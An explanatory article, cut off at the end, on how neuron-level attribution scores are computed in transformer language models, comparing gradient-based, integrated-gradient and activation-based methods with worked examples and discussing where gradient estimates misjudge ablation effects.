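# How reliable neuron-level attributions are in large language models, and whether gradient magnitude reveals noise

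## What is a neuron in a language model, and what does an attribution score claim about it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It contains hundreds of thousands or millions of small computing units called neurons. A neuron-level attribution is a number that represents how much one neuron contributed to a particular output. For example, after the words "The parents", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", and an attribution method scores each neuron's contribution to that difference. Researchers can measure a contribution directly by changing the neuron and running the model again, but doing this for every neuron is slow. Most methods therefore estimate the contributions from gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to each neuron, which a computer can calculate for all neurons at once. These estimates can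 be badly wrong, so it would be useful if the size of a gradient indicated which ones are unreliable.

Researchers use attribution scores for several purposes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, groups the practical uses of such methods under better alignment, better capability and better efficiency. The scores also serve basic research. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used neuron scores to track how models learn subject-verb agreement during training. Another use is pruning, and *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes cutting a model down to the components that one task needs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) edited a classifier that was predicting people's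 professions from their gender. They switched off the features that a person judged irrelevant, and accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Those features were learned combinations of activations rather than single neurons, but they were found with the same kind of score. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, are also interested in auditing, because a traced mechanism may reveal reasoning steps that don't appear in the model's output.

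The errors that matter most depend on how the attribution scores are used. Someone pruning a model needs the low scores to be right, because deleting a neuron whose score is wrongly low damages the model. Someone editing a model is more concerned with whether the high scores are right.

### From tokens to neurons

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step before each block, layer *i* updates it as

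$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where *a* is the output of the attention block and *m* the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention moves information between positions, so that the number of a subject can reach the place where the model predicts the verb. The MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Any component can therefore affect the logits directly, through its own addition to the total, and also indirectly, by changing what later layers receive.

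Neurons sit inside the MLP. Most recent models use a gated version, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced under the name SwiGLU:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\big[\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\,\big]$$

Two matrices each expand the input *x* into a longer vector. SiLU, a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones towards zero, acts on every entry of the gate vector, and the symbol ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The result in square brackets is the vector of MLP activations, *h*. A neuron is one coordinate of it:

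$$h_j = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate},j}\cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{up},j}\cdot x)$$

The down-projection then multiplies each *h<sub>j</sub>* by a fixed vector, column *j* of *W*<sub>down</sub>, and adds up the products. So a neuron supplies one number per token, which sets how far the residual stream moves along that vector, or against it when the number is negative. Older models without the gate have a single input matrix, but the neuron also comes after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection.

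Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in total, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Arora and colleagues studied most closely, has this layout. The same calculation gives about 6.7 million neurons for the 405-billion-parameter model. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two separate items, so for a ten-token prompt on the 8-billion-parameter model, there are more than 4.5 million items to score.

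### Why activations and not outputs

The choice of vector matters because the MLP's activations *h* have 14,336 entries per layer in the 8B model, while its output *m* has 4,096, each a weighted sum of all the neurons in that layer. Some researchers call the coordinates of either vector "neurons". Marks and colleagues use the word for any coordinate of a model's internal vectors, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity.

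The case for activations rests on an argument about rotation, set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). If a network consisted of two matrices with nothing between them, one could rotate the intermediate vector in any way and have the second matrix undo the rotation, without changing the output. The individual coordinates would then mean nothing in particular. A function that acts on each entry separately removes this freedom. The simplest such function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The two results differ, so the original axes are special, and the activations are said to have a privileged basis.

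MLP outputs and the residual stream have no entrywise function of this sort, and in theory their axes are arbitrary. In practice they are slightly less arbitrary than that. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally blamed Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched residual-stream coordinates across pairs of models and found an average correlation of 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, though it appeared in all 12 pairs. They also warn that a privileged axis need not carry a single meaning: one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The rotation argument gives a reason to score neurons rather than arbitrary directions, and it is no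 guarantee that anyone can interpret what they find. (Arora and colleagues report that activations also yield much smaller sets of important units than outputs do.)

### The quantity to explain, and three ways to change a neuron

A score needs a target. Researchers call it the output metric, and for subject-verb agreement the usual choice is a difference between two logits:

$$m(x) = \text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is}), \qquad x = \text{"The parents"}$$

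If the two logits are 15 and 12, the metric is 3. This is also the difference in log probability, since the normalising term in softmax cancels. In *Attribution Patching*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda points out that the difference also removes anything that favours both candidate answers equally. A neuron that raises the logits of all verbs equally would score highly if the metric were the logit of "are" alone, but it scores zero on the difference. For questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues instead added up the five highest logits, which credits neurons for supporting any of the likely answers.

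The next choice is what value to give the neuron. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some dataset. Activation patching sets it to its value on another prompt, here "The parent". The following table shows an example with two invented neurons. For simplicity, each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the metric for both.

| | Neuron A: new value | Neuron A: fall in metric | Neuron B: new value | Neuron B: fall in metric |
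|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change ("The parents") | 4.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean ablation | 3.9 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Patching from "The parent" | 3.8 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Neuron A gives "are" a large and nearly constant advantage whatever the subject is. Neuron B tracks whether the subject is plural. Zero ablation scores A four times as high as B, while patching scores B ten times as high as A. Both rankings are correct because the methods use different counterfactuals. Zero ablation shows the result if the neuron had contributed nothing, mean ablation shows the result if it had stayed at its average level regardless of the prompt, and patching shows the result if it had taken the value it has when the subject is singular.

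Zero ablation sets a neuron to an arbitrary value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. Later layers may depend on the neuron's usual level even when that level carries no information about the task, so removing it can push them into states that never occur in normal use. Consistent with this, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits* found that the pruned model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation. Mean ablation is less disruptive, but its result depends on which texts go into the average, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that it can also push a model outside its normal range.

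Patching is the most targeted of the three, so it misses some relevant components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of two prompts that differ only in whether they concern Angela Merkel or Joe Biden. Patching between them finds the components that distinguish the two people but misses any that identify a political leader in general, since those behave alike on both prompts. The direction of the patch also changes what is tested. Nanda's setup inserts an activation from the clean prompt into a run on the altered one, which tests whether that activation alone is enough to restore the right answer. Patching the other way tests whether losing the activation breaks the answer. If another part of the model can substitute for a neuron, patching that neuron could restore the answer in the first test but leave it intact in the second.

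With a metric and a replacement value in hand, one can state exactly what an attribution score claims. It is a prediction of

$$m(x) - m(x;\ h_j \leftarrow h_j^{\text{ref}})$$

that is, of how far the metric would fall if neuron *j* took the reference value instead of its actual one. (Some papers, among them *Sparse Feature Circuits*, subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign.) Measuring this for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would take 458,752 runs per prompt, even with a neuron's activations at all positions changed together. Nanda's gradient-based shortcut needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, for all of them.

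### Judging a set of neurons

The prediction concerns one neuron at a time, and single effects need not add up. Two neurons that do the same job may each look dispensable when removing both would be ruinous. Researchers therefore also test whole sets. A set of components proposed as responsible for a behaviour is a circuit, and the two usual tests compare it with the full model *M* and with an empty circuit ∅, in which every neuron under study is ablated. Write *m*(*C*) for the average metric when only the neurons in *C* keep their real activations, and *m*(*M*∖*C*) for the average when only the neurons in *C* lose theirs. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues then use

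$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing, because a lower score means a more complete circuit.

Suppose the metric averages 3.2 in the full model and 0.2 with all neurons ablated. Keeping a circuit of 200 neurons and ablating the rest gives 2.6, so faithfulness is (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.2 − 0.2) = 0.8. Ablating only those 200 gives 1.7, so completeness is (1.7 − 0.2) / 3.0 = 0.5. The 200 neurons are enough to produce most of the preference for "are", but the model keeps half of it without them, so other neurons must also contribute to it. Faithfulness alone would not show this. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the ablated neurons include some that lowered the metric.

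Both figures depend on the choice of ablation and on which components are in scope. Yao and colleagues found it hard to say what "everything else" should include when testing small pieces of a model. Instead of measuring faithfulness, they patched in the chosen neurons' activations from the opposite sentence and measured how much of the shift caused by swapping the subject this reproduced. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that, in pairs of equally large circuits, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes reproduced the intact model's behaviour less well on new data, probably because replacing all the surrounding activations changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. A high faithfulness score is therefore good evidence about how the model behaves under ablation, but somewhat weaker evidence about how it normally behaves.

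### Three things called noise

Researchers often call attribution scores noisy, but they don't always mean the same thing. Yao and colleagues describe one scoring method as less noisy because its gradients better match the effects of real interventions. Nanda uses the word for quirks that come from using a single pair of prompts. In one of Nanda's examples, the model's built-in preference for the name John over Mary accounts for about a third of the total logit difference, and it cancels only after averaging over prompts with the names swapped.

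Approximation error is the difference between an attribution score and the measured effect of the intervention it estimates. This error can be large on a single prompt and just as large on average over a thousand. In that case, more data makes the average more precise without removing the error. A better estimation method would reduce the error, and running the intervention itself would avoid it.

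Sampling variation is the change in a score when someone draws different prompts of the same kind. Averaging over more independent prompts reduces it. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so four times as many prompts halve the error. Replacing gradients with real ablations does not remove this variation, because a neuron's true effect also differs from prompt to prompt.

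Chance selection happens when researchers score many neurons and keep only the highest-scoring ones. If none of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had any effect, and their scores were random draws from a normal distribution, about 620 would still score more than three standard deviations above the average. A researcher who saw only those scores would probably find them impressive. If the neurons scored high because of the particular prompts used, exact ablations on the same prompts would not expose the problem, but scoring the selected neurons again on new prompts would. Arora and colleagues chose their agreement circuits on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. This guards against chance in the result for each circuit as a whole, but a circuit can pass the test even if a fair number of its neurons were selected by chance.

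## How do the main methods compute a neuron's score?

Measuring the effect of an intervention exactly takes a separate forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for every neuron. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count a neuron separately at each token position, which gives 2.7 billion neurons to test for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Averaging over a hundred pairs of prompts would take a hundred times as many runs. The other methods all avoid these runs, but they differ in what they lose by doing so.

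### Gradient times activation and attribution patching

Hold the prompt fixed and think of the output metric *m* as a function of one neuron's activation. Write *h* for the actual activation, *h′* for the replacement value and *g* for the gradient at *h*. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve with its tangent at *h*:

$$m(h') \approx m(h) + g\,(h' - h)$$

Rearranging gives an estimate of the fall in the metric:

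$$m(h) - m(h') \approx (h - h')\,g$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation is 0.3. Patching lowers the activation by 1.5, and each unit changes the logit difference by about 0.3, so attribution patching estimates the effect as (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45. Gradient times activation uses zero as the replacement value, which gives 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. For mean ablation, the replacement value is the neuron's average activation. If that average is 1.2, the estimate is (2.0 − 1.2) × 0.3 = 0.24. The gradient is the same in all three cases, and only the change in activation differs. A neuron with a large gradient can therefore still get a low score. Under attribution patching, a neuron with a gradient of 3.0 scores zero if its activation is the same on both prompts.

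The backward pass computes all the gradients at once by applying the chain rule from the metric back through the layers, and it takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position, for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

These gradients include indirect effects. If a neuron in layer 5 affects the output through a neuron in layer 20, both neurons' scores include that effect, so adding scores across layers counts it twice. Within a single MLP, the neurons' scores add up to the estimated effect of patching the whole MLP.

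Researchers also differ on where to take the gradient. Nanda patches into the altered prompt and takes the gradient on that prompt, while Kramár and colleagues patch into the clean prompt and take it there, so "attribution patching" results from two papers can be estimates of different interventions. If the gradient in the example were 0.9 at the other end, where the activation is 0.5, using it would give an estimate of 1.35 instead of 0.45.

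Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, and argues that false negatives then matter more than false positives, because a researcher can check a suspicious high score by actually patching the neuron. Kramár and colleagues turn this into a procedure in which they rank components by the absolute value of the estimate and then run real patches in that order. It is feasible to run a thousand real patches but not 2.7 billion. The procedure can still miss an important neuron if its estimate ranks too low to be checked.

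### Integrated gradients and its three versions

The gradient at a single activation gives a poor estimate of the effect if the gradient changes between the two activations. Suppose the gradient in the example falls steadily from 0.9 at an activation of 0.5 to 0.3 at an activation of 2.0. Its average over that range is 0.6, so the true effect is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, twice the estimate from attribution patching. Integrated gradients (IG) approximates this average using the gradients at several points in the range.

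Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced IG in 2017 to score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. For input *i*, with *x* the actual input and *x′* a baseline such as a black image, the score is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, m\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the whole input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. In practice, one averages the gradient over *n* evenly spaced points. The scores of all the inputs add up to *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x′*), a property called conservation. (Many papers call it completeness, which has nothing to do with the completeness of a circuit.)

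A hidden neuron is not an input, so applying IG to it requires choosing what to move from the baseline to the actual value. Three choices are in use, and papers often call all of them "integrated gradients".

**Conductance** moves the input and lets the neuron follow. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined it as the part of the inputs' IG scores that flows through the neuron. Their formula needs the derivative of the neuron with respect to every input, and their implementation scaled so badly that they limited one experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then proved that the sum over inputs simplifies to

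$$\text{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_j^{(k)}\,\big(h_j^{(k)} - h_j^{(k-1)}\big)$$

At each step *k* along the input's path, conductance multiplies the neuron's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous step. Conductance inherits conservation, so the scores in a hidden layer sum to the total change in the metric. In a transformer, however, the neurons of one MLP account only for the part of that change that goes through the MLP, because the residual stream carries much of the signal past it.

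**IG-inputs** also moves the input, but averages the gradient before multiplying it by the neuron's total change. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) developed it to score connections between attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, and found that five steps were enough.

**IG-activations**, from Marks and colleagues, runs the model on the actual input and changes the activations themselves in ten steps. If it changed one neuron at a time, the result would converge on the exact effect of patching that neuron, but this would take more runs than patching it directly. Marks and colleagues therefore process units in parallel when none depends on another, as with neurons in the same layer, and repeat the procedure at each depth. Processing a 32-layer model one layer at a time, with ten steps per layer, takes 320 backward passes.

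An example with the same neuron shows how far the three methods can differ. Suppose the input moves from "The parent" to "The parents" in four steps, and the neuron does nothing for the first two steps before its activation rises quickly.

| Step | Activation | Gradient | Change in activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
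| 4 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Conductance is the sum of the last column, 0.65. IG-inputs multiplies the average of the four gradients, 0.7, by 1.5 to get 1.05. IG-activations moves the activation in four equal steps, which gives an average gradient of 0.525 and a score of 0.79. The true effect is 0.90. With more steps, conductance and IG-activations both approach 0.90, but IG-inputs approaches about 1.16, because it includes the high gradients from the stretch where the neuron's activation wasn't changing. Arora and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, and add that IG-inputs approximates conductance reasonably well when the activation changes at a fairly constant rate. The example is also simplified, because it assumes that the gradient depends on this neuron alone. In a real model, the gradient also depends on all the other neurons that are changing at the same time, so none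 of the three methods has to converge on the effect of patching one neuron.

It is unclear whether the extra passes are worth the added computation. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores with real ablations in an image classifier, using groups of neurons called filters. Gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured effects, and conductance only 0.79. They had expected something like this because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. When they instead used each method to choose five filters and trained a small classifier on them, conductance did better, with an accuracy of 68.9% against 56.9%. Shrikumar and colleagues ablated a tenth of a layer's neurons together in a digit classifier and compared the change in output with the sum of the scores. The average error was about 458 for their version of conductance and 457 for the gradient times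 the difference from the baseline, but the running times were 564 and 14 seconds. They warn against expecting the same elsewhere, because the simple product fails where the gradient is flat. Hanna and colleagues did find that IG produced more faithful circuits than attribution patching on many language tasks. Results of that kind support using IG in language models more than the mathematics does.

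### Knowledge neurons and the routine that followed

Most current studies of the neurons behind a particular ability follow a routine that began with Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021). In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, they looked for the neurons that express a fact in BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks and has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues wrote several prompts, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", using about nine templates per type of fact. They used IG to score each neuron's effect on the probability of the right answer, raising its activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps, and kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score for that prompt. Some of these would respond to grammar or to particular words instead of the fact, so they kept only neurons that passed this threshold on a large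 enough share of the prompts, reasoning that differently worded prompts have little in common besides the fact. They then set the remaining neurons' activations to zero, or doubled them, and looked at the answer.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The small number of neurons partly reflects a choice by Dai and colleagues, who started the required share of prompts at 70% and adjusted it until the average for each type of fact fell between two and five neurons. The main finding is the effect on the answer, although later researchers have disputed whether such neurons store facts.

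Dai and colleagues' formula is closest to IG-activations with a baseline of zero. As written, it varies one neuron at a time, which would require more than six million gradient calculations per fact for 36,864 neurons, 20 steps and nine prompts. They report a running time of 13.3 seconds, so they presumably varied many neurons together.

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) summarise the routine as computing a score, taking the top *k* neurons and intervening on them. They list studies that applied it to social bias, languages and cultures, and apply it to law themselves, using multiple-choice questions from China, the US and Switzerland. But IG needs several passes per example, which they considered too much computation for models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, so they used gradient times activation instead. In *Neuron-Level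 Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) made the same choice. The current version of the routine therefore uses a score that takes less computation than the original, and it usually selects thousands of neurons, where Dai and colleagues selected about four.

### Scores without gradients

The score that takes the least compute is the size of the neuron's activation, which needs one forward pass and no gradients. It works badly. When Dai and colleagues used it as their baseline, setting the neurons it chose to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by only 1.5%. In the image classifier that Dhamdhere and colleagues tested, its correlation with the effect of ablation was 0.07. An activation's size doesn't reflect how later layers use it, and some neurons are highly active on almost any text. In BERT, two unrelated facts shared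 an average of 1.92 of their roughly four neurons under this score, compared with 0.09 under IG.

Comparing activations between prompts with the property of interest and prompts without it removes the neurons that are always active. The two invented neurons in the earlier table of ablations, A and B, would then score 0.2 and 2.0. This method finds neurons that track the property, but a neuron may track the number of the subject without influencing the verb. Multiplying the activation difference by the gradient would turn the method into attribution patching. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) instead keeps neurons whose activation difference exceeds one threshold, then discards those that fall below a second threshold on GradCAM, a score that weights activations by gradients. With separate thresholds, a large difference can't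 make up for a small gradient, as it can when the two are multiplied.

Studies of language-specific neurons often count how often a neuron's activation is positive on texts in each language. Yamamoto and colleagues didn't use this method for culture because it treats all negative activations as zero, although they can also carry information. Also, a text about a culture doesn't express that culture in every token, whereas a French text is French throughout.

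The most developed alternative is the log-probability increase score, which Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed because they considered IG and patching too slow for millions of neurons. Let *r* be the residual stream just before the MLP adds its output, and *d<sub>j</sub>* the column of the down-projection that belongs to neuron *j*. For an answer token *w*, the score is

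$$\log p(w \mid r + h_j d_j) - \log p(w \mid r)$$

Here *p* comes from applying the model's final matrix and softmax directly to the vector, as if there were no later layers. The score is how much more likely the neuron's own contribution makes the answer.

Yu and Ananiadou give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first token has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises this probability to 0.20. A neuron that adds 6 to the first and 4 to each of the others also raises it to 0.20, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Scoring neurons by how much they add to the first logit would rate the second neuron twice as highly, while the increase in log-probability is about 1.8 for both.

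The score skips the later layers, so it leaves out all of a neuron's indirect effects. Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons it finds value neurons. They search separately for query neurons, which help to activate value neurons, by taking the inner product of a neuron's output vector with the input weights of a value neuron. They report that the important value neurons all lie in deep layers. A score that counts only direct contributions would probably favour those layers, so this finding is weaker evidence than it seems about where the model stores its knowledge.

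In their main test, they set the ten highest-scoring neurons for each prompt to zero. In Llama-7B, this lowered the average probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 9.2%. Zeroing ten neurons chosen by activation size raised it slightly, to 22.9%. Their score also did better than six others. None of the scores tested needs a backward pass, so the experiment doesn't show how theirs compares with gradient times activation, which needs one.

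### The methods compared

In the table below, *h′<sub>j</sub>* is the replacement or baseline activation, *n* is the number of steps, and *L* is the number of layers. A bar over the gradient *g<sub>j</sub>* means it is averaged over the steps.

| Method | Score for neuron *j* | Passes for one prompt or pair | What the score measures or estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact intervention | $m(h_j) - m(h'_j)$ | One forward pass per neuron | Measured effect of replacing the activation |
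| Gradient times activation | $h_j\,g_j$ | 1 forward, 1 backward | Effect of setting the neuron to zero |
| Attribution patching | $(h_j - h'_j)\,g_j$ | 2 forward, 1 backward | Effect of giving the neuron its value from another prompt |
| Conductance | $\sum_k g_j^{(k)}\,(h_j^{(k)} - h_j^{(k-1)})$ | About *n* forward and *n* backward | Share of the change in output that passes through the neuron as the input changes |
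| IG-inputs | $(h_j - h'_j)\,\bar g_j$, moving the input | About *n* forward and *n* backward | Approximately the same as conductance |
| IG-activations | $(h_j - h'_j)\,\bar g_j$, moving the layer's activations | About *n* × *L* forward and backward | Neuron's share of the effect of replacing its whole layer |
| Activation size | $\lvert h_j \rvert$ | 1 forward | How active the neuron is |
| Activation difference | $h_j - h'_j$ | 2 forward | How strongly the neuron responds to the property |
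| Log-probability increase | $\log p(w \mid r + h_j d_j) - \log p(w \mid r)$ | 1 forward, plus a projection per neuron | Direct contribution to the answer, without later layers |

RelP, which Arora and colleagues prefer to IG, keeps the form of attribution patching but changes the backward-pass rules. Another family of methods trains a mask over neurons.

### From scores to a list of neurons

A formula gives each neuron a separate score for each token in each prompt. To list the neurons for "law" or "culture", a researcher has to combine millions of these scores, and how they do so can change the list as much as the choice of formula.

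The first is how to treat signs. A positive score means that the neuron supports the output, and a negative score means that it opposes the output. Onami and colleagues average the signed scores and take the top of the list, so they find only supporting neurons. Marks and colleagues select by absolute value, as do Hanna and colleagues, who point out that choosing the highest signed scores would give a circuit that performs better on the task but would discard components that matter because they lower performance. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses both ends of the list, taking the top neurons as "good" and the bottom ones as "bad", and drops any neuron that is good on one example and bad on another.

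A neuron's score also depends on whether one takes the absolute value before or after averaging over prompts. If a neuron raises the metric by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its signed average is 0 and the average of its absolute scores is 1. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute estimates to avoid missing neurons like this, but random variation then no longer cancels out. Suppose a neuron has no real effect and its scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 prompts, the signed average will typically be within about 0.1 of zero, while the average absolute score stays near 0.8 however many prompts one adds.

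Combining scores across tokens raises a similar problem. On a ten-token prompt, one neuron might score 0.1 at every token while another scores 0.6 at one token and −0.1 at the other nine. The sums are 1.0 and −0.3, so the first neuron ranks higher, but the maximums are 0.1 and 0.6, which reverses the order. Yamamoto and colleagues take the maximum, which suits neurons that matter at a single word, such as the name of a dish. The sum better matches their later experiment, in which they switch neurons off, because it is the first-order estimate of the effect of removing a neuron at every position. Marks and colleagues sum over tokens when the prompts vary in form. When all the prompts follow one template, they keep the positions separate and average each one over examples.

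Methods differ in how they combine a neuron's scores across prompts. Onami and colleagues take a plain average. Yamamoto and colleagues weight each prompt by the probability the model gives to the right answer, because they consider a confident correct answer more informative. Dai and colleagues count the prompts on which the neuron's score passes a threshold, so an enormous score counts no more than one just above the threshold.

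Yamamoto and colleagues also subtract a control. Their prompts are multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries, and many neurons will score highly because they help the model answer multiple-choice questions of any kind. The researchers therefore compute the scores again with the question removed from each prompt, leaving only the options and instructions, and subtract the result. They then discard the neurons that rank in the top 1% on a reading exercise where the answer is a country named in the passage. Suppressing the remaining neurons lowered performance on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% and left general language tasks largely unaffected. The researchers score entries of the gate vector and parts of the attention block instead of the product *h<sub>j</sub>*.

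Onami and colleagues selected neurons without a control of this kind, and seem to have included many that are not specific to one task. When they suppressed the top 0.5% of neurons for PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B fell from 78.8% to zero. PIQA questions have two options, so a model that had lost only its common sense would still get about half of them right by guessing. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 selected neurons were the same for all seven tasks, which ranged from law to translation. Onami and colleagues later removed these shared neurons, and report that suppressing the rest affected mainly the intended task.

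The last choice is how to select neurons from their scores. A single ranking of the whole model selects more neurons from layers with high scores, while a quota for each layer includes neurons from every layer, even those that contribute little. How much this matters depends on what is scored. Arora and colleagues found that the top-scoring MLP activations were spread fairly evenly across the layers, but the top-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two. Yamamoto and colleagues set quotas by component type, at 1% for the MLP and 0.2% for attention. They chose these percentages by suppressing increasing numbers of neurons in one model until further suppression hurt general tasks about as much as cultural ones. Onami and colleagues rank all neurons together and select a top percentage rather than use a fixed score threshold, because suitable thresholds may differ between tasks.

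The number of neurons in a given percentage also depends on which units are ranked. If 5,570 neurons are 0.5% of the total for Llama 3.1 8B, the total is about 1.1 million. The model has only 458,752 MLP neurons in the sense used here, so the ranking must include many other coordinates. The "top 0.5%" in one paper may therefore contain more than twice as many units as the "top 0.5%" of the same model in another.

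## When does a gradient misjudge the effect of removing a neuron?

Gradient times activation and attribution patching both approximate the output metric as a linear function of the neuron's activation, so any nonlinearity between the actual activation and its replacement can cause an error. The estimate can be too low or too high. It can also be accurate for each of two neurons separately but misleading about the effect of removing both together.

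### Saturation, redundancy and backup behaviour

A gradient can miss a neuron's effect when the metric saturates. Suppose the metric is *m*(*h*) = min(*h*, 1), which rises with the neuron's activation *h* up to 1 and then stays flat. At *h* = 2, the gradient is 0, so gradient times activation is also 0. But removing the neuron lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient as *h* goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the true effect.

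When two neurons are redundant, gradients can correctly estimate the effect of removing either one but miss the effect of removing both. Let *m* = min(*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>, 1), with both activations at 1.5. Both gradients are 0, and removing either neuron has no effect because the other keeps *m* at 1. Removing both lowers *m* by 1. IG scores depend on which activations change along the path. If one neuron rises from zero while the other stays at 1.5, its score is 0. If both rise from zero together, their sum reaches 1 a third of the way along, so each scores 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5. These scores add up to the joint effect but overstate the effect of removing one neuron.

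In backup behaviour, a later component compensates when a neuron is removed. Let *m*(*h*) = *h* + max(0, 0.5 − *h*), where the neuron's activation *h* is 1. The second term is the backup, which is zero unless the activation drops below 0.5, when it makes up the shortfall. The gradient at 1 is 1, so the estimated effect is 1, but removing the neuron lowers the metric only from 1 to 0.5.

| Example | Gradient | Gradient times activation | IG | Effect of removal |
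|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundancy, one neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 or 0.5 | 0 |
| Redundancy, both neurons | 0 and 0 | 0 in total | 1 in total, if both move | 1 |
| Backup behaviour | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The saturated neuron matters twice as much as the one with a backup, but ranking them by gradient would reverse their order. A gradient of zero can also mean that a neuron has a duplicate.

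When other components back up a neuron, it is debatable whether the gradient's estimate or the measured effect of removal is wrong. The neuron supplies the whole metric in the intact model, but removing it cuts the metric by only half. Kramár and colleagues warn that activation patching can assign low effects to components because later components compensate. An attribution score that matched the patching result perfectly would have the same limitation.

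### AtP* and the components that attribution patching misses

Kramár and colleagues published the first systematic study of these errors in language models in their 2024 paper on AtP*. They found two main causes of false negatives, which are components with a large effect but a low estimate.

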